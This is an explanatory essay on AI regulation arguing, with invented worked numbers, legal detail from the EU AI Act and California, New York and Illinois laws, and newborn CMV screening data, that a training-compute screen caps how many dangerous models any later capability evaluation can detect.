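# How a training-compute screen limits the detection of dangerous AI models

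## What is a screen-then-evaluate regime, and how are its errors counted?

Governments that want to regulate the most capable AI models must first decide which models to examine, because thorough testing is slow and most models are harmless. Several laws and proposals reserve closer scrutiny for models whose training used more than a threshold amount of computation, a quantity that is easy to look up. A *screen-then-evaluate regime* applies this idea in two steps. First, a *compute screen* flags every model above the threshold and no others. Then evaluators test the flagged models for a specified dangerous capability, and the regime treats only those that test positive as dangerous.

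Either step can miss a dangerous model or flag a harmless one. The regime's overall error rate depends on how these errors combine, and some will remain no matter how good the tests become.

### Compute, cutoffs and evaluations

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, while feeding it data. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this uses, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Chip speed is a different quantity, measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

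A single Nvidia A100, a processor for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of them, and reaching 10^26 would take ten times as many. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing would cost roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. These estimates use rental prices that they call optimistic and exclude staff and earlier test runs.

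A *FLOP cutoff* is the amount of training compute above which the screen flags a model. Because training has stages, the cutoff needs a rule for which stages to count. A developer first pre-trains a model in one very large run, then refines it by fine-tuning on narrower data, by reinforcement learning and by other methods. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and that recounting each version would be a great burden because many companies may fine-tune the same model. Yet they also cite estimates that such refinements can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so a count that excludes them is simpler but less informative about the finished model.

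A *capability evaluation* is a set of tests for whether a model has a specified dangerous capability, such as the ability to give expert-level help with making a biological weapon. It requires an existing model and is laborious to do properly. Heim and Koessler want evaluators to fine-tune and otherwise enhance the model first, so that the tests measure its full abilities and not only those it shows initially.

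### The case for a filter

Heim and Koessler propose using training compute to select models for scrutiny and evaluations to decide what restrictions those models need. Much of their case for compute is practical. A developer can easily calculate the figure from the model's design or from hardware records. It is available before deployment, and a fair estimate is available before training, because developers plan runs that use tens of thousands of processors. Firms that rent out computing power can check the figure without seeing the model's architecture or data. The screen excludes small companies and academics, who cannot afford such large runs. Compute is also hard to game because, if training methods stay the same, a developer who reduces it to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model, whereas the same developer might adjust a benchmark score with little sacrifice.

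A compute screen is useful only if training compute is related to danger. Heim and Koessler call compute's correlation with capabilities and risks its most important feature, and perhaps its most controversial. The evidence begins with *scaling laws*, which are empirical relationships between training compute and a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have more scope for harm.

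Each of these links is imprecise. Ability can jump while loss falls smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and that performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The harm that results from a model's abilities also depends on factors outside the model, including how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope when they try. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk", and accept that some high-compute models may raise minimal concerns and some low-compute models could pose significant risks.

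Proponents of a compute cutoff argue that the consequences of crossing it should match the quality of the evidence it provides. Because compute is easy to measure but an imprecise sign of danger, the cutoff should trigger light, revisable duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. Burdensome and irreversible measures should wait for better evidence, which evaluations can supply. Regulators may impose some precautions at the cutoff, provided that a developer can drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary. Other fields also screen before they evaluate. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then undertakes a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires systemic risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.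 The Institute for Law & AI's article likewise describes the compute cutoff as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

This is persuasive as an argument about proportion, but it depends on the factual claim that models below the cutoff are highly unlikely to pose risks of large-scale harm. Even if that is true of nearly all of them, the few exceptions may be a sizeable share of all dangerous models.

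### How far the law follows the pattern

The European Union comes closest to a screen-then-evaluate regime. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text of the EU AI Act as of 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments, keeps the cutoff at 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model above the cutoff is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classified as a model with systemic risk. The Commission can change the cutoff by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate models below the cutoff as having systemic risk. *Article 55* requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate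 systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Heim and Koessler read these provisions as a legal version of their own scheme, in which compute is used to select models and evaluation results determine which mitigations a provider must apply. That reading depends on the codes of practice that fill in the details, because Article 55 doesn't specify a test result at which the duties no longer apply.

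In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced a cutoff of 10^26 operations in 2023, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office. California and New York have since written the same figure into law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that used more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the act). New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, uses almost the same wording (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Both states count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, and the EU counts cumulative training compute, so all three go against Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training.

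New York changed its definition in 2026 but kept the same compute threshold. The version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 also required a model to have cost more than $100 million in compute, and it covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning new models trained to imitate it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that the March 2026 amendments removed both provisions, leaving the compute threshold to determine which models are covered.

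The cutoffs held for the rest of the year. In October, *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gave 10^25 FLOP for the EU and 10^26 for the two states. Bills in Congress would add mandatory federal rules, but none had become law as of late November, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. One proposal would set a federal cutoff at 10^25. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). By his figure, the states' cutoff is now about a tenth of the leading models' compute. In July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model that reached that cutoff, according to Heim and Koessler. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January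 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definition.

The two state laws follow the two-step pattern only in part. Larger developers (both acts set a revenue condition) must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the developer sets capability thresholds, assesses its models against them and applies mitigations according to the results, so the developer designs the second stage. New York's original act would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Cooley notes that the amendments deleted this ban. Neither state now bans deployment because of a bad evaluation result.

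Other duties depend on compute alone. Any developer deploying a model in California that was trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report of basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions, regardless of the model's capabilities. When compute alone determines a duty, the screen is the only test, so no later step corrects the error if a harmless model falls above the cutoff or a dangerous one falls below it. The two-stage error calculation applies only where the result of an evaluation changes what happens next.

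### Counting the errors

A screen can catch too many models if its compute cutoff is low and miss too many if it is high. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that a line drawn too broadly puts unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models. Judging how serious either problem is requires counting the errors. The following example shows how to do this with invented numbers, which are not estimates for real models.

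Suppose 1,000 models exist and 20 of them are dangerous, meaning they have the specified capability. The compute screen flags 50 models, of which 15 are dangerous and 35 are harmless. Evaluators test those 50. The evaluation is positive for 12 of the 15 dangerous models and, wrongly, for 7 of the 35 harmless ones.

| Invented example | Dangerous | Harmless | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the cutoff, never evaluated | 5 | 945 | 950 |
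| Above the cutoff, evaluation negative | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Above the cutoff, evaluation positive | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous models that a test marks positive. The screen marks a model positive by flagging it, and it flags 15 of the 20 dangerous models, so its sensitivity is 15/20, or 75%. *Specificity* is the share of harmless models that a test marks negative. The screen leaves 945 of the 980 harmless models unflagged, so its specificity is 945/980, or about 96.4%. Even with specificity this high, the screen flags 35 harmless models, more than the total number of dangerous models in the example.

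The *base rate* is the share of dangerous models in the population being counted, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Both the base rate and the screen's specificity depend on which models are counted. If another 1,000 small, harmless models, all below the cutoff, were added to the invented example, the base rate would halve to 1% and specificity would rise to about 98.2%. Sensitivity would stay at 75%, because the screen would still find the same 15 dangerous models. A regulator could therefore report a better specificity by counting more trivial models, or by counting each fine-tuned copy of a small model separately.

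*Positive predictive value*, or PPV, is the share of models marked positive that are dangerous. It is easy to confuse with sensitivity because both have the number of dangerous models marked positive as the numerator. Sensitivity divides that number by all dangerous models, a column total in the table, while PPV divides it by all models marked positive, a row total. A legislator who wants to know what share of dangerous models the regime will find needs the sensitivity, while a developer whose model has tested positive will care more about the PPV.

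All four quantities require a definition of "dangerous" that doesn't depend on the result of either test. If a legislator declared every model above the cutoff dangerous, the 50 flagged models would all count as dangerous and the other 950 as harmless. The screen would then have 100% sensitivity and specificity, even if nobody had learned what any of the models can do. If "dangerous" instead meant "tested positive", 19 models would count as dangerous, including 7 that are in fact harmless, and the evaluation would have no errors by definition. The screen would also appear to miss nothing, because nobody tested the models below the cutoff. The 5 dangerous models below the cutoff and the 3 that passed the evaluation would not be counted as dangerous, although they could do just as much harm.

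The legal term "frontier model" can be mistaken for "dangerous model". California and New York define it by training compute, so a harmless model can qualify. For counting errors, the definition of a dangerous model has to state what the model can do and under what conditions. A possible starting point is the definition of catastrophic risk in California's act, which includes expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. One would still have to specify how much fine-tuning, which tools and how skilled a user to assume, since a model that can't give this assistance on its own may be able to with fine-tuning, tools and a skilled user. A model is then dangerous if it would give the assistance under the specified conditions, whether or not anyone has ever tried to obtain it.

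The EU's term "high impact capabilities" would not work as a definition of dangerous models. The AI Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as better models are released. A model that could help build a weapon would stop qualifying once enough better models had appeared, even if its own abilities had not changed.

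## Why can no later evaluation detect more than the compute screen lets through?

A dangerous model below the FLOP cutoff never reaches the evaluators, so they cannot find it, however good their tests are. The regime can therefore detect at most the share of dangerous models that the screen passes on. This share is the regime's *detection ceiling*.

### The derivation

Let D be the number of dangerous models in the population. The screen flags F of them, and T of those F then test positive in the evaluation. The regime's overall sensitivity is T/D. Multiplying and dividing by F gives

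T/D = (F/D) × (T/F)

Here F/D is the screen's sensitivity, and T/F is the evaluation's sensitivity among flagged dangerous models. T cannot be larger than F, so T/F is at most 1, and multiplying F/D by it cannot increase F/D. Hence T/D ≤ F/D. The two are equal only if every flagged dangerous model tests positive, or if the screen flags no dangerous models, in which case both are zero.

The same statement in the notation of probability, where the vertical bar means "given that the model is", reads

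P(flagged and positive | dangerous) = P(flagged | dangerous) × P(positive | flagged and dangerous)

Medical statisticians use this formula for tests in sequence. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) express the sensitivity of a sequence in terms of the sensitivity of the first test and the conditional sensitivity of the second. They add that when the first test is poor, its false negatives keep patients who have the disease from getting the second test, so the whole sequence performs badly even if the second test is very sensitive.

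The proof doesn't assume that the two stages are independent. T/F is measured among the flagged dangerous models, so it already includes any tendency for large models to be easier or harder to evaluate than small ones. Independence matters only when someone replaces T/F with a figure from elsewhere, such as the evaluation's sensitivity among all dangerous models. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* (Gass, 2020), an article on tests for neglected tropical diseases, gives an example in which a test with 95% sensitivity is followed by one with 80% sensitivity. The combined sensitivity is 95% × 80% = 76%, but Gass warns that this result relies on independence. If the tests are not independent, the combined sensitivity could differ from 76%, but it could not exceed 95%.

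Gass also explains that health workers typically start with a highly sensitive test, which catches nearly everyone who may be infected, and use a slower or more expensive test only to confirm the positives. The case for a compute screen rests largely on compute being cheap to measure and available early. Those are good reasons to put the screen first only if it is also sensitive enough.

### Eight missed models

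In the invented example of 1,000 models, the screen flags 15 of the 20 dangerous ones and the evaluation is positive for 12 of those 15. Overall sensitivity is 15/20 × 12/15 = 12/20, or 60%. Even a perfect evaluation would raise it only to 15/20, or 75%.

The regime misses 8 of the 20 dangerous models, or 40%. Evaluators wrongly clear 3 of them and never see the other 5. A regulator who audited only the evaluators' work could find at most those 3 and, having found them, would conclude that the regime misses 3 of 15 dangerous models, or 20%. A claim that an evaluation catches 80% of dangerous models is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether the 80% refers to all dangerous models or only to the ones that evaluators were able to test.

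Better tests can add only the 3 dangerous models that the evaluation wrongly cleared, so even a perfect evaluation would raise the number found from 12 to 15. If the screen instead flagged all 20 dangerous models and the evaluation's sensitivity stayed at 80%, evaluators would find 16.

| Invented example | Dangerous models flagged | Of those, testing positive | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
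| Original regime | 15 of 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Perfect evaluation, same screen | 15 of 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Screen flags every dangerous model, same evaluation sensitivity | 20 of 20 | 16 | 80% |

Perfecting either stage raises overall sensitivity to that of the other stage, so perfecting the weaker stage gains more. In the invented example, the screen is slightly weaker, at 75% against 80% for the evaluation. If the evaluation had been positive for only 9 of the 15 models, or 60%, perfecting it would have found 6 more models, while perfecting the screen would have found only 3 more.

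The comparison doesn't include harmless models, and a screen that flags more dangerous models will usually flag more harmless ones too. It also holds only if the evaluation would work as well on the 5 small models as on the 15 large ones, which it may not.

Repeating the evaluation can catch dangerous models that the first round missed, but only among those the screen flagged. Suppose that evaluators test the 50 flagged models again and treat a model as dangerous if either round is positive. If the second round also catches 80% of dangerous models, regardless of the first round's results, it will find on average 2.4 of the 3 that the first round missed, raising the total from 12 to 14.4. A third round would raise it to about 14.9, and further rounds would bring it closer to 15 but never above it. In practice, the gain would probably be smaller, because rounds that use similar methods tend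 to miss the same models. Repetition also produces more false alarms. The first round is positive for 7 of the 35 harmless models, and an equally error-prone second round would add 5 or 6 of the remaining 28.

The regime flags a model only if it is above the compute cutoff *and* tests positive, so it misses every dangerous model below the cutoff. Using a second laboratory, a longer test or a more skilled team on the same 50 models would not change this, and neither would testing the other 950 if the regime ignored the results.

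### Further conditions joined by "and"

Legislators often add other conditions to the compute threshold. Fanshawe and colleagues call it the "unanimity" rule when a sequence requires every test to be positive. Under this rule, an added condition can exclude dangerous models but can't bring any in. The ceiling on detection becomes the share of dangerous models that meet all the conditions, which is no higher than the share that meet any single condition. This holds even for a condition unrelated to a model's abilities, such as the size of the company that made it.

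The American state laws add a condition to the compute cutoff. In AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, a frontier developer counts as "large", and so needs a safety framework, only if it and its affiliates had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The act doesn't require a smaller developer to evaluate its model for dangerous capabilities, even if the model's training compute is above the cutoff.

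The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same revenue figure and adds other conditions. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's commentary, adds that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Such a company would therefore not take on a frontier developer's duties by giving a harmless model tools that made it dangerous.

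Illinois has followed the two other states, and the engrossed text of its bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, defines a frontier model and a large frontier developer in nearly the same words as theirs. Governor Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many of its obligations starting in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). It is the first American law to require an outside audit of large AI developers. The audit is annual and covers compliance with the act, but only developers above the $500 million line must pay for one (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

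According to a California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53, amendments introduced the revenue condition, at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. A later Assembly analysis lists the increase to $500 million among several changes that answered opponents' concerns, along with the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold. Both changes reduced the burden on developers, but neither could raise the ceiling on what later evaluations can detect.

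Suppose, in the invented example, that only 12 of the 15 flagged dangerous models come from developers with enough revenue. The ceiling falls from 15/20 to 12/20, or 60%. The original regime's overall sensitivity was also 60%, but the new regime would need a perfect evaluation to reach it. With the original test results, the new regime would find between 9 and 12 dangerous models, depending on how many of the 3 excluded models had tested positive.

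The condition's practical effect depends on who trains large models. Because it is based on the previous year's revenue, a new company with rich investors and few customers could train a model above 10^26 operations without counting as a large developer. A well-funded startup could afford the computing, which was estimated in 2024 at about $70 million. California's legislature seems to have recognized this gap, since it acknowledges in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

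### A precedent in newborn screening

Paediatricians have measured a ceiling of this kind in screening for congenital cytomegalovirus (CMV), a viral infection that a baby acquires before birth. Most infected babies seem healthy, though some have hearing loss at birth or develop it later. Many hospitals use a *targeted* algorithm: they give every newborn a hearing test and look for the virus only in babies who fail it. *Congenital CMV and Hearing Loss* (Fowler, 2026) reports that Utah was the first American state to adopt this algorithm, in 2013. The hearing test corresponds to the compute screen, and the virus test corresponds to the capability evaluation.

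*A Targeted Approach for Congenital Cytomegalovirus Screening Within Newborn Hearing Screening* (Fowler, McCollister and colleagues, 2017) reports hearing and virus results for 99,945 newborns at seven American medical centres, including babies who passed the hearing test. Of these newborns, 443 had the infection, but only 31 of the 443 failed the hearing test. A targeted algorithm, which tests for the virus only in babies who fail the hearing test, could therefore have detected at most 7.0% of the infections, even with a perfect virus test.

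That comparison is harsh, because the targeted algorithm is mainly meant to find babies whose hearing the virus has damaged, and its ceiling for that purpose is much higher. Of the 35 infected babies who had hearing loss in their first weeks, 20 failed the hearing test and 15 passed, so the ceiling is 57% (95% confidence interval 39% to 74%). Fowler and colleagues suggest that the hearing test may miss mild losses or losses at particular frequencies, and that some babies may have lost hearing after the test. A better virus test would not fix any of these problems.

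Virus tests vary in sensitivity. In Minnesota, *Dried Blood Spot PCR for Detection of Congenital Cytomegalovirus Infection and Disease* reported a sensitivity of 93.1% for saliva tests, and of 72.4% and 79.3% for dried blood tests at two laboratories. If the same figures held for the 20 babies with hearing loss who failed the hearing test, dried blood would identify about 14 to 16 of them and saliva about 19. Choosing the saliva test would therefore help identify more of those 20, but it would make no difference for the 15 babies who had passed the hearing test.

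The targeted algorithm remains attractive because it requires far fewer virus tests. Only 961 of the 99,945 newborns failed the hearing test, so hospitals would have run fewer than 1% of the tests that universal testing requires. Minnesota, Connecticut, Ontario and Saskatchewan have nevertheless begun to test all newborns for CMV. Fowler's 2026 review reports that few others are moving quickly to do the same, partly because most infected babies will never lose their hearing and monitoring all of them is burdensome and expensive.

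The case also shows how the product formula can mislead when its two factors refer to different groups. In *Comparison of Overall Sensitivity and Specificity across Different Newborn Screening Algorithms*, Schleiss, Panther and colleagues (2023) modelled the algorithms from published accuracy figures. They multiplied the hearing tests' sensitivity to hearing loss (87%) by the virus tests' sensitivity to infection (90%), and obtained 79% for targeted testing against 90% for universal testing. These two results aren't comparable, because the 79% is a share of the 150 babies with hearing loss in their hypothetical population (118 babies), while the 90% is a share of the 500 infected babies. Targeted testing would therefore find only 24% of the 500, which is still far above the 7.0% that Fowler and colleagues measured. (The modelled count for universal testing, 491, is also inconsistent with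 90.2% of 500, which is 451.) Schleiss and colleagues describe their results as a mathematical exercise, and their broad conclusion, that universal testing finds several times as many infections, still holds after the correction.

People can make the same mistake with a compute screen. A study might show that a FLOP cutoff catches 95% of the models with the highest general benchmark scores. Multiplying that 95% by an evaluation's sensitivity to bioweapons assistance would not give the regime's overall sensitivity, because the two figures describe different groups of models. The
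calculation needs the percentage of models capable of such assistance that the screen flags, which may be much lower.

### Models that come to notice anyway

The screen-then-evaluate regime does not detect dangerous models below the cutoff, though they may be discovered in other ways. Their developers may test them voluntarily, outside researchers may examine them, or an incident may reveal what they can do. Suppose that outside researchers discover 2 of the 5 dangerous models below the cutoff in the invented example. Then 14 of the 20 dangerous models are known, or 70%, but the regime has still detected only 12, or 60%. Crediting the regime with the other 2 would overstate what the law achieves and hide the fact that those discoveries would be lost if the researchers ran out of money.

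The ceiling does rise if the law provides a *second route*, meaning any way for a model below the cutoff to be selected for evaluation. If the researchers' reports obliged a regulator to have those 2 models evaluated, 17 of the 20 dangerous models could reach evaluators and the ceiling would be 85%. California's act only encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the cutoff, and a report doesn't automatically lead to an evaluation. Incident reports also come late, because most of the incidents the act defines involve actual death, injury or other harm, which a capability evaluation is supposed to help prevent.

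Medicine has informal detection as well. *Timing of congenital cytomegalovirus diagnosis and missed opportunities* points out that many babies with the classic symptoms of CMV will get a virus test whatever their hearing result, so doctors rarely rely on the hearing test alone to decide whom to test. How much this adds varies. When Slovenia tested 5,556 newborns for the virus in a pilot, doctors confirmed 10 infections. All 10 babies had passed their hearing test, and nobody had suspected the infection at birth, although 6 met the pilot's criteria for symptomatic disease. The pilot's report, *Universal Dried Blood Spot Screening for Congenital Cytomegalovirus*, puts the rate at 1.80 infections per 1,000 births, compared with 0.09 per 1,000 in earlier registry records of ordinary clinical detection. On those figures, doctors had been noticing about one case in 20, though the estimate is rough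 because the pilot confirmed only 10 cases.

That ratio should not be applied to AI. A doctor has little to notice in a baby without obvious symptoms, whereas thousands of people may probe a publicly released model within days. But a model a company uses only internally gets no such attention. The Slovenian figures are a reason to count informal detections before relying on informal detection.

### Weighting models by expected harm

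Sensitivity counts every dangerous model equally, so it may understate how useful a compute screen is. If the largest models could do the most damage, a screen that missed a few small ones would still cover most of the danger. Weighting each dangerous model by the harm expected from it if it went undetected accounts for this. *Harm-weighted sensitivity* is the total weight of the dangerous models that the regime finds, divided by the total weight of all dangerous models.

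Suppose, in the invented example, that each of the 15 dangerous models above the cutoff has a weight of 4 and each of the 5 below it has a weight of 1. The flagged models then account for 60 of the total weight of 65, so the weighted ceiling is about 92%, much higher than the unweighted 75%. The 12 models that the regime finds have a combined weight of 48, so its weighted sensitivity is about 74%.

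The weights could also be higher for the small models. A small model is cheap to run, and if its developer lets anyone download it, far more people may be able to misuse it than could misuse a large model behind a company's access controls. If each model below the cutoff had a weight of 4 and each model above it a weight of 1, the total would be 35 and the weighted ceiling 15/35, or about 43%. The greater ability of large models is therefore not enough to show that the weighted ceiling is high, because the weights must also reflect how many people can use each model and what safeguards apply to it.

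In the CMV data, adjusting for severity raises the ceiling. Of the 35 infected babies with hearing loss, 19 had a moderate or greater loss, and 13 of those 19 failed the hearing test. If a hospital cares only about losses of that severity, in effect giving mild losses a weight of zero, the ceiling rises from 57% to 68%. The numbers are small, but we would expect a rise if severe losses are easier to detect. The other six babies with moderate or greater loss passed the hearing test, so under the targeted algorithm they would not have been tested for the virus.

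The same proof works when each model is weighted by its expected harm. D, F and T become the total weights of the dangerous models, the flagged dangerous models and the flagged dangerous models that test positive. T still cannot exceed F, so harm-weighted sensitivity cannot exceed the share of expected harm that lies above the cutoff. That share reaches 100% only if the dangerous models below the cutoff carry no expected harm.

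## How do the errors of the two stages combine when they are related?

The product formula for overall sensitivity requires the evaluation's sensitivity among flagged dangerous models, which a regulator may not know. Evaluators may instead report how their test performed on a wider set of models. Multiplying that figure by the screen's sensitivity gives the correct overall sensitivity only if the evaluation works equally well on dangerous models above and below the FLOP cutoff.

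### The textbook formulas

Let Se₁ and Sp₁ be the sensitivity and specificity of the screen. Let Se₂ and Sp₂ be the sensitivity and specificity that the evaluation would have if evaluators ran it on every model, flagged or not. The textbook formulas for two tests in series are

overall sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂

overall false-positive rate = (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless models that a test marks positive, or 1 minus the test's specificity. Multiplying the two tests' sensitivities, or their false-positive rates, gives a smaller number than either test has alone, so two tests in series miss more dangerous models than either test alone but raise fewer false alarms.

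*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) gives a COVID-19 example. Everyone takes a rapid test with 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity, and those who test positive then take a laboratory test with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Together the tests find 70% × 90% = 63% of infections, with a false-positive rate of 3% × 2% = 0.06%. Among 100,000 people of whom 20,000 are infected, the rapid test alone would raise 2,400 false alarms and miss 6,000 infections, while the two tests together would raise 48 false alarms and miss 7,400 infections.

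These formulas assume *conditional independence*. For a compute screen, this means that dangerous models above the cutoff would be just as likely to test positive as dangerous models below it, and the same holds for harmless models. Across a mixed population, the two stages will still agree more often than chance because both have some ability to pick out dangerous models. *Conditional dependence* is any link between the two stages' results that remains within the dangerous group or within the harmless group.

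Pokharel and colleagues assumed independence because they lacked reliable data on the link, so the assumption may be wrong. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) write in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* that the assumption is common in medicine because it simplifies the mathematics and manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on one another.

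### Adding a covariance term

If the stages are conditionally dependent, each product needs a correction. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, add a covariance for each group. In the terms used here,

P(flagged and positive | dangerous) = Se₁ × Se₂ + cov(dangerous)

P(flagged and positive | harmless) = (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) + cov(harmless)

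The first line is the overall sensitivity, and 1 minus the second is the overall specificity. Each covariance is the difference between the share of models that both stages mark positive and the share expected if the stages were independent. It is positive if the stages tend to agree and negative if they tend to disagree. The two covariances may have opposite signs.

In the invented example, evaluators tested only the 50 flagged models and found 12 of the 15 dangerous ones. If they had also tested the other 950, and 2 of the 5 dangerous models below the cutoff had tested positive, the evaluation would have detected 14 of all 20 dangerous models, so Se₂ is 70%. If the two stages were independent, overall sensitivity would be 75% × 70% = 52.5%, or 10.5 models. The regime finds 12, or 60%, so the covariance is 0.60 − 0.525 = 0.075.

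The prediction is too low because the evaluation is better at detecting large dangerous models than small ones. It detects 12 of 15 above the cutoff, or 80%, and 2 of 5 below it, or 40%. The 70% is an average of these two rates, weighted by the number of models on each side. The covariance depends directly on the gap between them:

cov(dangerous) = Se₁ × (1 − Se₁) × (sensitivity above the cutoff − sensitivity below it)

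With the invented numbers, the covariance is 0.75 × 0.25 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.075, as before. The covariance is zero if the evaluation is equally sensitive above and below the compute threshold. It is safe to multiply the screen's sensitivity by the evaluation's sensitivity for all models only in that case.

Validating the evaluation on an unrepresentative collection of models could cause a larger mistake. A team might use only small models because they are cheap to run. In the invented example, the team would measure a sensitivity of 40%. A regulator who multiplied that by 75% would predict that the regime finds 30% of dangerous models, which is half the true figure.

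Statisticians often convert the covariance into a correlation, which is easier to compare between studies. For dangerous models,

correlation = cov(dangerous) / √(Se₁ × (1 − Se₁) × Se₂ × (1 − Se₂))

In the invented example, the correlation between the two stages' results on dangerous models is about 0.38. It can't be 1, because the stages would have to agree on every dangerous model, and one marks 15 of them positive while the other marks 14.

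### The limits on joint detection

Even with no information about the link, the two sensitivities restrict how many dangerous models both stages can detect:

max(0, Se₁ + Se₂ − 1) ≤ overall sensitivity ≤ min(Se₁, Se₂)

The upper limit holds because the number of models that pass both stages cannot exceed the number that pass either stage. The lower limit holds because 15 dangerous models are above the cutoff and 14 would test positive. These add up to 29, but only 20 dangerous models exist, so at least 9 must be in both groups. Böttcher and colleagues call these limits the Boole–Fréchet inequalities and note that no tighter limits are possible when only the individual sensitivities are known.

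In the invented example, the overall sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 45% to 70%. The table shows how many of the 14 models that would test positive must fall above and below the cutoff to produce each result.

| Invented example: 14 of 20 dangerous models would test positive | Above the cutoff (15 models) | Below the cutoff (5 models) | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 9 | 5 | 45% |
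| Independence (an average) | 10.5 | 3.5 | 52.5% |
| The example as given | 12 | 2 | 60% |
| Highest possible | 14 | 0 | 70% |

The regime finds the fewest dangerous models, 9, if the evaluation would detect all 5 of the small ones, because the regime never tests them. It finds the most, 14, if the evaluation would miss all 5, because the regime would have missed those models anyway. The evaluation's sensitivity is 70% in both cases.

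As long as the two sensitivities add up to at least 100%, the width of the range of possible overall sensitivity equals the share of dangerous models that the more sensitive stage misses, which here is the screen's 25%. Improving the evaluation's sensitivity from 70% to 75% would move the range up without narrowing it, whereas improving the screen would narrow it. If the screen caught 19 of the 20 dangerous models and the evaluation would detect 14 of the 20, overall sensitivity would have to be between 65% and 70%. Anyone confident that either stage misses very little can mostly ignore dependence between the stages when estimating overall sensitivity, but dependence matters a good deal when both stages miss a substantial share of dangerous models.

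A positive link between the errors of the two stages also reduces the benefit of a more inclusive screen. In the invented example, extending the screen to all 20 dangerous models allows the regime to find 16 of them if the evaluation keeps its 80% sensitivity. If the evaluation detects only 2 of the 5 small models, the regime finds 14.

### Why medical tests tend to agree

Dendukuri and Joseph treat positive covariance as the usual case in medicine because diseases vary in severity. They studied *Strongyloides*, an intestinal parasite. A technician who examines a stool sample is more likely to see the parasite if the patient is heavily infected. If a second test also works better on severe cases, the two tests will tend to succeed or fail together, even if neither directly affects the other.

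The invented example could have arisen in the same way. Suppose that 10 of the 20 dangerous models are strongly capable, and that all 10 are above the cutoff and test positive. The other 10 barely meet the definition of dangerous. Five of these are above the cutoff and five are below it, and the evaluation detects 2 of the 5 on each side. The screen and the evaluation are unrelated within each group of 10, but across all 20 models the evaluation detects 12 of the 15 above the cutoff and 2 of the 5 below it. A yes-or-no definition of danger can make the two stages dependent by putting very different models in the same category.

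Fanshawe and colleagues report data on 1,309 adults with symptoms who took the faecal immunochemical test twice. The test detects traces of blood in stool, and doctors use it to decide which patients to investigate for bowel cancer. Ten of the adults had cancer. The first test was positive for 9 of them and the second for 8, all of whom had also tested positive the first time. If the two results were independent, 72% (90% × 80%) of the patients with cancer would be expected to test positive both times, but 80% did. The correlation between the two results among these 10 patients was 0.667.

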